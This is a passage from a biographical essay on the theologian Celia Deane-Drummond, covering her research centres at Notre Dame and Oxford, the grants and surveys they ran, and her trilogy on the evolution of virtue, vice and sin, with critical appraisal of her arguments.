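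Her work with Fuentes gave her a more useful idea, which biologists call niche construction. Organisms change their surroundings, and so change the conditions under which their descendants evolve, as beavers do when they dam a stream. Deane-Drummond combined this idea with theodrama in a 2013 paper, and the following year she, Fuentes and the philosopher Grant Ramsey presented a joint panel at Durham on how humans construct a "community niche". Niche construction strengthens her account of evolution as a drama, because a creature that alters the world for its descendants takes part in the drama. However, an organism can change its surroundings without responding to God, as barley does when it changes the soil it grows in.

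The Dominican friar McDonough, in *A marriage of biology and theology* (2017), admired Deane-Drummond's command of both subjects but thought she had misread Aquinas on grace. She had suggested that one might understand grace as a growing awareness of a God who is always present. Aquinas holds that God is present to everything he creates, but that grace is a new kind of presence that changes the person who receives it. Awareness could emerge gradually as brains and societies evolved. Deane-Drummond can prefer this gradual account of grace, but she can't attribute it to Aquinas, for whom grace is a gift that no evolutionary history can supply.

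McDonough also objected that Deane-Drummond compared unlike things under a single name. Zoologists who write of altruism don't mean what Aquinas meant by charity, and a biologist who attributes forgiveness to hyenas uses the word very differently from a theologian. Deane-Drummond had made much the same complaint about Moltmann's borrowings from ecology. McDonough thought philosophers should clarify the terms before anyone attempted a synthesis, and called the book a "forced marriage", or at least a premature one.

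McDonough's objection is too strict where experiments can help clarify the terms. If a dog stops offering its paw once a second dog gets food for the same trick, it may be reacting to unequal treatment, or it may simply have noticed the food. An experimenter can check by leaving food in view with no second dog present. But the objection holds for charity in Aquinas's sense, which is friendship with God, because no such test could show that an animal has it.

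Both reviewers also found the book hard to read. McDonough complained of turgid sentences, and Shepherd complained that there were too many theories and voices on a single point.

The book has implications for transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their present physical and mental limits. If people become human partly through bodily life among other creatures, someone who escaped the animal body would lose part of what had made them human. Deane-Drummond has written and edited essays on transhumanism. She also co-edited *Technofutures, Nature and the Sacred* (2015) with Sigurd Bergmann and Bronislaw Szerszynski, one of her Lancaster collaborators from the 1990s. According to the University of Oxford, she co-wrote a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine* with six others on the risks of using virtual environments in psychiatry.

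### The centre and its money

Notre Dame established the Center for Theology, Science and Human Flourishing in 2015, with Deane-Drummond as director. Rutledge, in *Center for Theology, Science and Human Flourishing Appoints New Assistant Director*, lists its aims as fostering research across theology and science, equipping the scholars who do it and shaping public conversation. Terrence Ehrman, a priest with degrees in both biology and theology, was appointed assistant director in 2016. Outside grants for Deane-Drummond's large collaborative projects at Notre Dame came to $5 million, whereas the centre at Chester had run on a few thousand pounds a year.

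Some of that money came from the John Templeton Foundation for the Human Distinctiveness Project, which she directed with Fuentes. According to the University of Notre Dame, the project was to train theologians in evolutionary and archaeological anthropology and support research on the evolution of wisdom. In February 2016 the university announced a further $60,000 for the pair to study humility, wisdom and grace in human evolution. The research on wisdom ended with a conference in London in July 2017. That October, in *The Evolution of Human Wisdom*, Deane-Drummond and Fuentes (2017) took up the difficulty that accounts based on reproductive advantage have in explaining why human minds can do so much that is unrelated to reproduction. Their second book, *Theology and Evolutionary Anthropology*, was published in 2020.

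### Does laboratory work shape character?

The centre's largest project was much closer to Deane-Drummond's first career. Templeton Religion Trust's *Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science* records a grant of $3,114,507, running from January 2016 to June 2019. She led the project with the psychologist Darcia Narvaez and with Thomas Stapleford of Notre Dame's Program of Liberal Studies. They wanted to know whether a laboratory's daily routine shapes the character of the people who work there, and whether habits acquired there help or hinder them in family, religious and civic life.

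Hammock explains in *"Developing Virtues in the Practice of Science" Project Receives $3.1 Million Grant* that the team defined virtues as dispositions of thought, feeling and behaviour that lead people to advance both their own good and their community's. Psychologists would survey scientists, while ethnographers joined biology laboratories at Notre Dame and Durham, helping with the practical work and treating each laboratory as a field site. A smaller study of musical ensembles provided a comparison. Musicians also train for years and depend on one another, so any difference between them and scientists was less likely to be caused by skilled teamwork in general.

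Reilly and Narvaez surveyed 259 laboratory scientists in the United States, 156 of whom worked at universities. The scientists rated thirty qualities, such as accountability and generosity, first for how a good scientist ideally behaves and then for how they themselves would ideally behave. Statistical analysis grouped the qualities into intellectual virtues, relational virtues and virtues tied to a scientist's role. The scientists also answered questions about their moral reasoning, wisdom, workplace and conduct.

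People who set a higher ideal of intellectual virtue for themselves reported less antisocial behaviour at work. A rise of one standard deviation in that rating was associated with a fall of 0.275 standard deviations in antisocial behaviour, after allowing for their other ideals and for how selfish or supportive they found their laboratory. With everything else held equal, people who rated relational virtues more highly reported slightly more antisocial behaviour, though this may be a statistical by-product of the overlap between the ratings. The full analysis explained only 14 per cent of the variation in antisocial behaviour, and personal ideals did not significantly predict helpful behaviour.

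The respondents described their own conduct and were surveyed only once. The survey therefore can't show whether laboratories form character or whether people of a certain character choose to work in them, which the project had set out to learn.

The ethnographers were better able to see how habits form. In the University of Notre Dame's *Meticulousness and the Virtues of Patience and Perseverance*, one of them described a woman in a laboratory repeating a practised set of moves, with small adjustments based on her notes. The same description could have fitted a choir rehearsal, and the ethnographer thought that only someone who took part would notice the differences. In the University of Notre Dame's *Daily Heroes*, Louise Bezuidenhout drew attention to technicians and early-career researchers, who stay while generations of students pass through and often teach newcomers to do routine work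 well.

Bezuidenhout and Dori Beeler, another of the project's ethnographers, later argued that when research ethics courses hold up famous scientists as examples, as they often do, they treat success as a sign of virtue and leave out people who were good mentors or colleagues. They recommended teaching with ethnographies of laboratory life instead, and compared one about the invention of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, with an autobiography covering the same events.

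The study of musicians contributed to *Moral and Intellectual Virtues in Practices* (2022), in which Reilly, Narvaez and colleagues analysed how scientists and musicians talked about honesty, integrity, trust, precision, imagination and creativity. They started from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that people learn virtues through practices, meaning shared activities with their own goals and standards. They concluded that their evidence supported MacIntyre, since one cannot properly understand a virtue apart from the practice in which people exercise it. This finding concerns what people take honesty to mean, not whether years in a laboratory or an orchestra make anyone more honest.

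Deane-Drummond, Stapleford and Narvaez edited the papers from the project's final conference as *Virtues and the Practice of Science* (2019). In the introduction, the University of Notre Dame team conceded that its guiding questions remained "to some extent unresolved" after three years. The grant ended in June 2019, and Deane-Drummond left for Oxford that year. By the time the book on scientists and musicians appeared, Narvaez had retired and the other authors had moved elsewhere.

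### Animals as persons

In 2018 Deane-Drummond finished *Theological Ethics Through a Multispecies Lens*, the first of three volumes on the evolution of wisdom, and Oxford University Press published it in 2019. The book examines the origin of virtue. She told Camosy that compassion, justice and wisdom are not "a bolt on to our brutish nature". Other animals show tendencies that she compared to preludes, from which human cultures later developed the virtues. On this view, people become good by developing their animal nature rather than suppressing it.

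She started from Aquinas, who recognised that other animals have a kind of prudence and show affection for one another. But he attributed their apparent good sense to instinct and thought that full virtue requires reason and free choice. A sheep that runs from a wolf judges rightly but has not deliberated. Deane-Drummond departed from Aquinas by treating the difference as a matter of development. This was easier to do for compassion, which an animal may show without reflecting on it, than for wisdom, which in Aquinas's account includes taking counsel.

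Her second argument came from evolutionary anthropology. Early humans lived among other animals, hunted them and later tamed them, and she saw strong reason to think that human morality developed through those relationships. People saw the animals around them as agents and even as persons. In *The Wisdom of the Liminal* she had already contrasted the views of the anthropologist Tim Ingold with those of Pat Shipman. Ingold holds that hunter-gatherers live with animals on terms of trust, and that domination came only with domestication. Shipman holds that early humans valued animals as a new kind of tool. Shipman's account is a difficulty for Deane-Drummond's argument, because learning to manage animals as tools would have taught humans much more than compassion.

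From this she argued that people should treat animals as persons. This was her sharpest break with Aquinas, who adopted the ancient definition of a person as an individual with a rational nature. It also went further than her position in 2014, when, on McDonough's reading, she took no strong stand on whether humans owe animals anything as a matter of justice. But the history alone is not enough to support her conclusion. Hunters may have regarded a bear as a person and been mistaken, just as people have regarded rivers and storms as persons. The case for personhood has to rest on what animals can do, and her evidence is that they show preludes to virtue.

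Four scholars discussed the book at a panel of the American Academy of Religion. According to Campion Hall's *American Academy of Religion Discusses Latest Book by Celia Deane-Drummond*, one comment was that she might have begun with sin, given the extinction of species and people's failure to connect with other creatures. She replied that she had deliberately written a more positive book, because remorse over broken relationships with animals makes no sense to people who have never thought they had any. That is a fair reason for the order, but it leaves the evidence one-sided. Animals also kill rivals and abandon their young, and those tendencies could be preludes to human vice. Deane-Drummond recognised that readers might think she meant that nature tends towards virtue unaided, and she devoted the second volume to vice.

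She intended the book as an alternative to animal rights, and hoped that people would bring a multispecies approach to every moral decision, not just to farming or conservation. She did not work out what this would require in practice. She admitted to Camosy that there were "unsolved puzzles" about which animal should come first in difficult cases, but she thought that developed compassion, wisdom and justice provide "all the tools we need to make good choices".

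If introduced rats were eating the chicks of a rare seabird on an island, a strict defender of animal rights would refuse to kill the rats, while a conservationist concerned only with species would kill them. Deane-Drummond would want the island's warden to be compassionate, wise and just, but two wardens with all those virtues could still disagree. The reviewer of her book on genetics had made the same point about prudence. If the rats and the birds both count as persons, the choice is even harder, because people do not ordinarily think it right to kill some persons to save others.

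## The Laudato Si' Research Institute at Oxford, from 2019

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a teaching letter) on the care of the earth, in 2015, six months before governments met in Paris to agree on limits to global warming. He argued that human activity is wearing out the earth and that the poorest people suffer most from the damage. He proposed integral ecology, the view that environmental harm and social injustice are one problem and need one response. If a mine poisons a river, for example, engineers can filter the water, but the villagers downstream will still have had no say over the mine, and the company can do the same in the next valley. He contrasted this view with what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating nature as raw material and every difficulty as a job for technology.

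### Founding the institute

The Laudato Si' Research Institute is best dated to 2019, the year it gives for its own opening, although some sources say 2018. Campion Hall's *A Year of Transformation* reports that the Jesuits in Britain began planning the institute in 2018 and had established it by late summer 2019. Deane-Drummond joined Campion Hall as a senior research fellow in 2018 and became the institute's founding director the following year, according to Jesuits in Britain's *LSRI Director awarded Oxford professorship of Contemporary Catholic Theology* (2026).

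In their original announcement, which the International Society for Science and Religion circulated as *Major new research institute at Campion Hall*, the Jesuits said the institute would run a research programme combining philosophy, ethics and theology with the natural and social sciences, and build a global network of scholars. Deane-Drummond had to set up the programme and the network, find partners and plan the institute's growth. She began with one colleague, Rebecca Artinian-Kaiser, and had a staff of eight by early 2022. The institute depends on grants and the Jesuits' support, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Laudato Si' Research Institute*.

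Deane-Drummond told Camosy in 2020 that she wanted to do more than teach people about the encyclical. The institute would treat the most marginalised people as "key players in creating alternative bases for knowledge". This goes further than consultation, in which experts frame the question and the people affected comment on the answer. The institute would also bring academics and activists together to benefit both.

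Deane-Drummond has been careful to separate the institute's work from activism. She told the bishops' conference that the institute was there to study how change comes about, not to bring it about. The distinction is less sharp in practice. One of the institute's staff, Edward de Quay, co-led a project with the Catholic diocese of Salford that published guidance on cutting the carbon emissions of church buildings. But she had reason to insist on the distinction, because the institute is named after a papal encyclical, which made some Oxford academics suspicious. "We're not a church propaganda machine," she told the National Catholic Reporter in 2022. Members of the institute now teach in the university's geography, international development and theology departments.

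In late 2020 the institute surveyed academics and others about their access to books on theology and integral ecology. Three quarters said restricted access significantly limited their research, and the problem was worst for academics in poorer countries. The institute responded with a free online collection of texts. In December 2023 Peter Rožič, a Jesuit who had run Georgetown University's Environmental Justice Program, became the first director of the institute's Integral Ecology Research Network. According to Campion Hall's *LSRI Appoints Dr Peter Rožič as Inaugural Director* (2023), his task was to set up research partnerships around the world, particularly with institutions in the Global South.

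The institute's work on mining comes closest to her original aim. The institute and the Catholic Peacebuilding Network at Notre Dame consulted church organisations, including at a conference in Bogotá in June 2025, about how the church can help communities that live near mines. The resulting report, *Catholic Approaches to Mining* (Montevecchio and Deneulin, 2025), points out that the move to renewable energy is itself increasing the demand for minerals. A country can therefore cut its emissions in ways that ruin somebody else's land, a trade-off that integral ecology is supposed to expose. Deane-Drummond had already edited a book on the subject with the theologian Hilda Koster, *In Solidarity with the Earth* (2023), which also covers toxic contamination and how gender affects who suffers from it.

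### What the theology adds

The phrase "integral ecology" is loose enough to cover almost any project that involves several disciplines. In *Pope Francis's Integral Ecology Paradigm* (2023), Deane-Drummond compared several reasonable readings of it and concluded that Francis had developed the idea as a theological response to the technocratic paradigm, based on traditional Catholic teaching about creation. She also connected it with natural law, the Catholic view that people can work out how to live by reasoning about human nature and the world, provided that natural law means more than a list of prohibitions. She said Francis had been "plagiarizing" to some degree from an older Catholic concept, integral human development, which holds that development should serve the whole person. But she thought he had added a message of his own.

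She warned that without its theological foundations, integral ecology becomes general cooperation between disciplines, which is valuable but misses what Francis meant. This is awkward for an institute that wants to work, as she put it, with "people of all faiths and none". A partner who doesn't believe in a creator can accept that poverty and pollution are connected and study the connection just as well. The theology may then explain why Catholics take part in the research but make little difference to how anyone does it.

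Deane-Drummond had criticised Moltmann for stretching the vocabulary of ecologists, and Francis stretches the word "ecology" at least as far. She accepts this in an article on the encyclical and the natural sciences, where she distinguishes the biologist's meaning from a wider theological one. She now objects to theologians who adopt scientific ideas uncritically, as she thinks the Brazilian theologian Leonardo Boff did with the Gaia hypothesis.

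### A survey of Christian environmentalists

From 2022 to 2025 Deane-Drummond helped to test how much theology matters to people already working on climate change, and whether environmental work was changing what Christians believe. Peter Manley Scott, with whom she had edited *Future Perfect?*, led the project at the University of Manchester. The other members were Gemma Edwards, a sociologist, and Finlay Malcolm, a postdoctoral researcher.

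The team worked with six organisations, including the Church of England dioceses of Manchester and Oxford and the Catholic diocese of Salford. The others were CAFOD, where Deane-Drummond had spent a year; Operation Noah, which helped persuade the Church of England to give up its fossil fuel investments; and Christian Climate Action, whose members protest alongside Extinction Rebellion. The University of Manchester's *Religion, Theology and Climate Change* (2025) describes the method. The researchers attended protests, committee meetings and training days between April and October 2023. That summer, 319 people rated a series of theological statements from 0 to 10. The team then interviewed 62 people, often asking them to explain a particular score.

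Respondents agreed almost completely that creation is a gift (9.6) and that humans are its stewards (9.3). They agreed much less that humans have dominion over creation (4.3). The statement that God is embodied in the world, a form of the panentheism Deane-Drummond had found in Moltmann's work, scored 8.2. More surprisingly, the idea that the whole creation, not just human beings, is in the image of God scored 7.3. Some interviewees had come to this view through feeling close to animals and trees.

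The team also described two roles: climate stewards, who concentrate on their own habits and their churches' buildings, and climate prophets, who challenge governments and companies. Many people took on both, but the balance differed between organisations. In Christian Climate Action, 74 per cent thought at least one of the strongest forms of protest, such as occupying land or disrupting transport, was justified, compared with 17 per cent in the diocese of Salford. Members of the two campaigning groups reported more grief, rage and helplessness, while members of the other four reported more hope and regret. The researchers suggested that people who blame the whole economic system see less chance of changing it. Angrier people may also be more likely to join campaigning groups.

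Agreement with a belief doesn't show that the belief moved anyone to act. Most interviewees had learned about climate change first, then looked for a theology that made sense of it, and 88 per cent of those surveyed named climate science as an influence on their views, compared with 66 per cent for scripture. To find out whether theology makes a difference, the team would also have needed to survey less active Christians. Church Times' *Panentheistic beliefs among Christian climate activists, report suggests* (2025) quotes the project's core claim, that climate change will matter morally to Christians only if it also matters to their understanding of salvation. The survey gives little support for that "only", since the highest scores went to gratitude, love of neighbour and responsibility, while two statements extending Christ's incarnation and saving work beyond humanity scored 7.7 and 7.4.

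The survey also reached few marginalised people. Of those surveyed, 84 per cent were white, 68 per cent were over 55 and about 88 per cent had been to university. The team recognised the problem and recruited a somewhat more varied group for interviews. The four researchers published their full account as *Changing Climate, Changing Religion* (2026).

Deane-Drummond used one of the survey's results in an essay for The Conversation after Francis died in April 2025. The essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *Three Ways Pope Francis Influenced Global Climate Action*, credited him with influencing climate summits, drawing attention to Indigenous people and inspiring activists. Francis had issued *Laudato Si'* before the Paris meeting and a sequel, *Laudate Deum*, before the 2023 meeting in Dubai, where almost 200 countries agreed to move away from fossil fuels. She wrote that he had "potentially"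 helped a little, and she was right to be cautious because her only evidence was the timing.

Her case for Francis's influence on activists is better. She reported that 61 per cent of the people surveyed named him when asked who had most influenced them to take climate action. The question was actually who had influenced their views on the environment, and the broadcaster David Attenborough came first with 65 per cent. But only 38 per cent of the respondents were Catholic, so even if all of them chose Francis, more than a third of the others must have too, which is remarkable for a pope in a largely Anglican group.

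### Where sin comes from

While building the institute, Deane-Drummond finished the trilogy she had begun at Notre Dame. In the first volume, she had argued that other animals show preludes to virtue. *Shadow Sophia* (2021) examines whether they also show preludes to vice.

She had been working on the question since March 2007, when she held the J. K. Russell Fellowship at the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences (CTNS) in Berkeley, California. CTNS's *The 2007 J. K. Russell Fellowship in Religion and Science* (2007) summarises her lecture, "The Evolution of Sin and the Redemption of Nature". Theologians usually divide evil into moral evil, which people choose, and natural evil, such as disease and earthquakes. She argued that this division is inadequate if some animals have a form of morality. A chimpanzee that kills a rival's infant, for example, fits neither category. She took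 the idea of a "shadow Sophia" from Bulgakov's account of God's wisdom in creation and used it as a symbol that could include different kinds of evil. She also thought that Christian teaching on the atonement, Christ's reconciliation of the world with God, should extend to the wrongs that animals do.

The lecture became an article, *Shadow sophia in christological perspective* (2008), in the journal *Theology and Science*. James Haag, Nathan Hallanger, William O'Neill and Robert John Russell discussed it in the same issue, and Deane-Drummond wrote an eleven-page reply. One of the responses, *Reflections on evolutionary theodicy* (2008), treated her idea as a theodicy, an attempt to reconcile a good God with the existence of evil. She had used that word in 2007, when she hoped that shadow Sophia would provide a theodicy with several voices. By the time she wrote the book, she no longer believed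 that a theodicy could reason evil away.

Deane-Drummond gives her clearest account of how sin began in a disagreement with Christopher Southgate, a British theologian who also trained as a scientist. Southgate thinks that evolution, with all its suffering, was the only way God could make a world of complex, feeling creatures. He therefore rejects the idea of a fall from paradise, and he sees an aspect of God's glory even in the ingenuity of the malaria parasite. In *Perceiving Natural Evil through the Lens of Divine Glory*, Deane-Drummond (2018) replied that this view makes God the source of violence.

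Deane-Drummond wanted to keep the Fall, but without a literal paradise or a single first couple, which genetics does not support. In her account, tendencies towards viciousness existed in animal communities long before there were humans. Sin goes beyond these tendencies because it is a self-conscious turning away from God. Chimpanzees show the tendencies but do not sin, because they are not aware of God. Sin began when early humans, as a group, became aware of God and fell away from what they might have become. Their animal inheritance helps to explain why they fell away so easily, but it did not force them to.

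She also preferred to call suffering inevitable rather than necessary, much as she had objected to Moltmann's talk of necessary birth-pangs. The two are different, since a surgeon needs to make a cut but does not need the bruise that always follows. On her view God does not use suffering as a tool. But a God who foresaw the suffering still decided to create, just as a surgeon who expects the bruise still decides to operate. She explained the inevitability by the evil, violence and sin already in the world, which is what needs explaining. Southgate doubted that any theology in which God creates from nothing can escape the charge of making God responsible for suffering, and hers seems as exposed to that charge as his.

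### Why vice deceives

The book is mostly about particular vices. According to Lily Abadal's 2023 review of *Shadow Sophia* in *Reading Religion*, Deane-Drummond works through the seven deadly sins, along with cruelty, lying, despair and others. She relies on Aquinas for the psychology of each and compares his account with what biologists and social scientists have found. Anger, for instance, has evolutionary uses, and the Bible attributes anger at injustice to God.

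She thinks this mixture of good and bad makes vice deceptive. She told Camosy that even the worst vices often seem good at first to the person who has them, and that people slide away from virtue so gradually that neither they nor their community may notice. Someone rightly angry about an injustice, for example, may come to enjoy punishing people without noticing the change. The slide is hard to reverse once a whole culture has made it.

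If she is right, her own ethics has a problem, because she had relied on prudence to tell good decisions from bad ones since her work on genetics, and vice distorts prudence. The seed company director whom Aquinas would accuse of sham prudence may sincerely feel prudent. Careful deliberation won't help much if a person can no longer recognise a good end.

Abadal thought the book unrivalled in its range, though some chapters read like long literature reviews. The more serious criticism was that Deane-Drummond dismissed Augustine's doctrine of original sin in about three pages. Augustine taught that all people inherit both a corrupted nature and guilt from Adam. Deane-Drummond also describes an inherited leaning towards evil, though she traces it to ancestors much older than Adam and leaves out the guilt. Her view is closer to Augustine's than her brief dismissal suggests, and his doctrine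 deserved a longer argument.

### The Spirit and the Oxford title

The third volume is *Morality's Future and the Transcendent* (2026). The University of Oxford also lists it as *Morality's Evolution and the Transcendent*, but Oxford University Press published it under the first title. Deane-Drummond told Camosy in 2020 that she planned for the book to show how the Holy Spirit can break vice's hold on a culture. It would also discuss the theological virtues of faith, hope and charity, which she regards as gifts that show how much people depend on God.

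That addresses the problem of deceptive vice. In Aquinas's account, people can acquire a virtue such as temperance by practising it, but they receive faith, hope and charity from God. Practice is little use to people whose judgement has gone wrong, since they will practise the wrong thing. They need help from outside, which for Deane-Drummond comes from the Spirit.

The volume extends the meaning of wisdom to include the human capacity to connect with the divine. This suggests an answer to McDonough's objection that no evolutionary history can supply grace. A capacity to know God could have evolved, as the capacity for language did, while grace itself comes from God alone. But this part of her argument depends on belief in the Spirit. A reader without that belief could still assess the evidence about animals in the first two volumes, but has much less reason to accept the remedy in the third.

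Her other recent work includes an ecumenical project for a Feast of Creation in Christ. She and Timothy Howles, the institute's associate director, wrote a 2025 article for *Theological Studies* about the early church's beliefs about creation and how they bear on the proposed feast. She is vice-president and a former chair of the Science and Religion Forum, and lead co-editor of a Cambridge University Press series on religion and ecology. She was a trustee of the International Society for Science and Religion until 2023. Villanova University in Pennsylvania awarded her its Civitas Dei medal for her contribution to the Catholic intellectual tradition. The citation includes *Shadow Sophia* and describes her as still a trustee of the society, which places the award between 2021 and 2023.

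In the summer of 2026 Oxford gave Deane-Drummond the title Professor of Contemporary Catholic Theology through its annual Recognition of Distinction exercise, which promotes academics to full professor for sustained and significant contributions to research and teaching. *Faculty of Theology and Religion celebrates Recognition of Distinction* (2026) lists two of her colleagues, Phil Booth and T. J. Mawson, as also receiving titles that year. Her next book, *A Sophianic Ecotheology of the Holy Spirit*, is expected in 2027.
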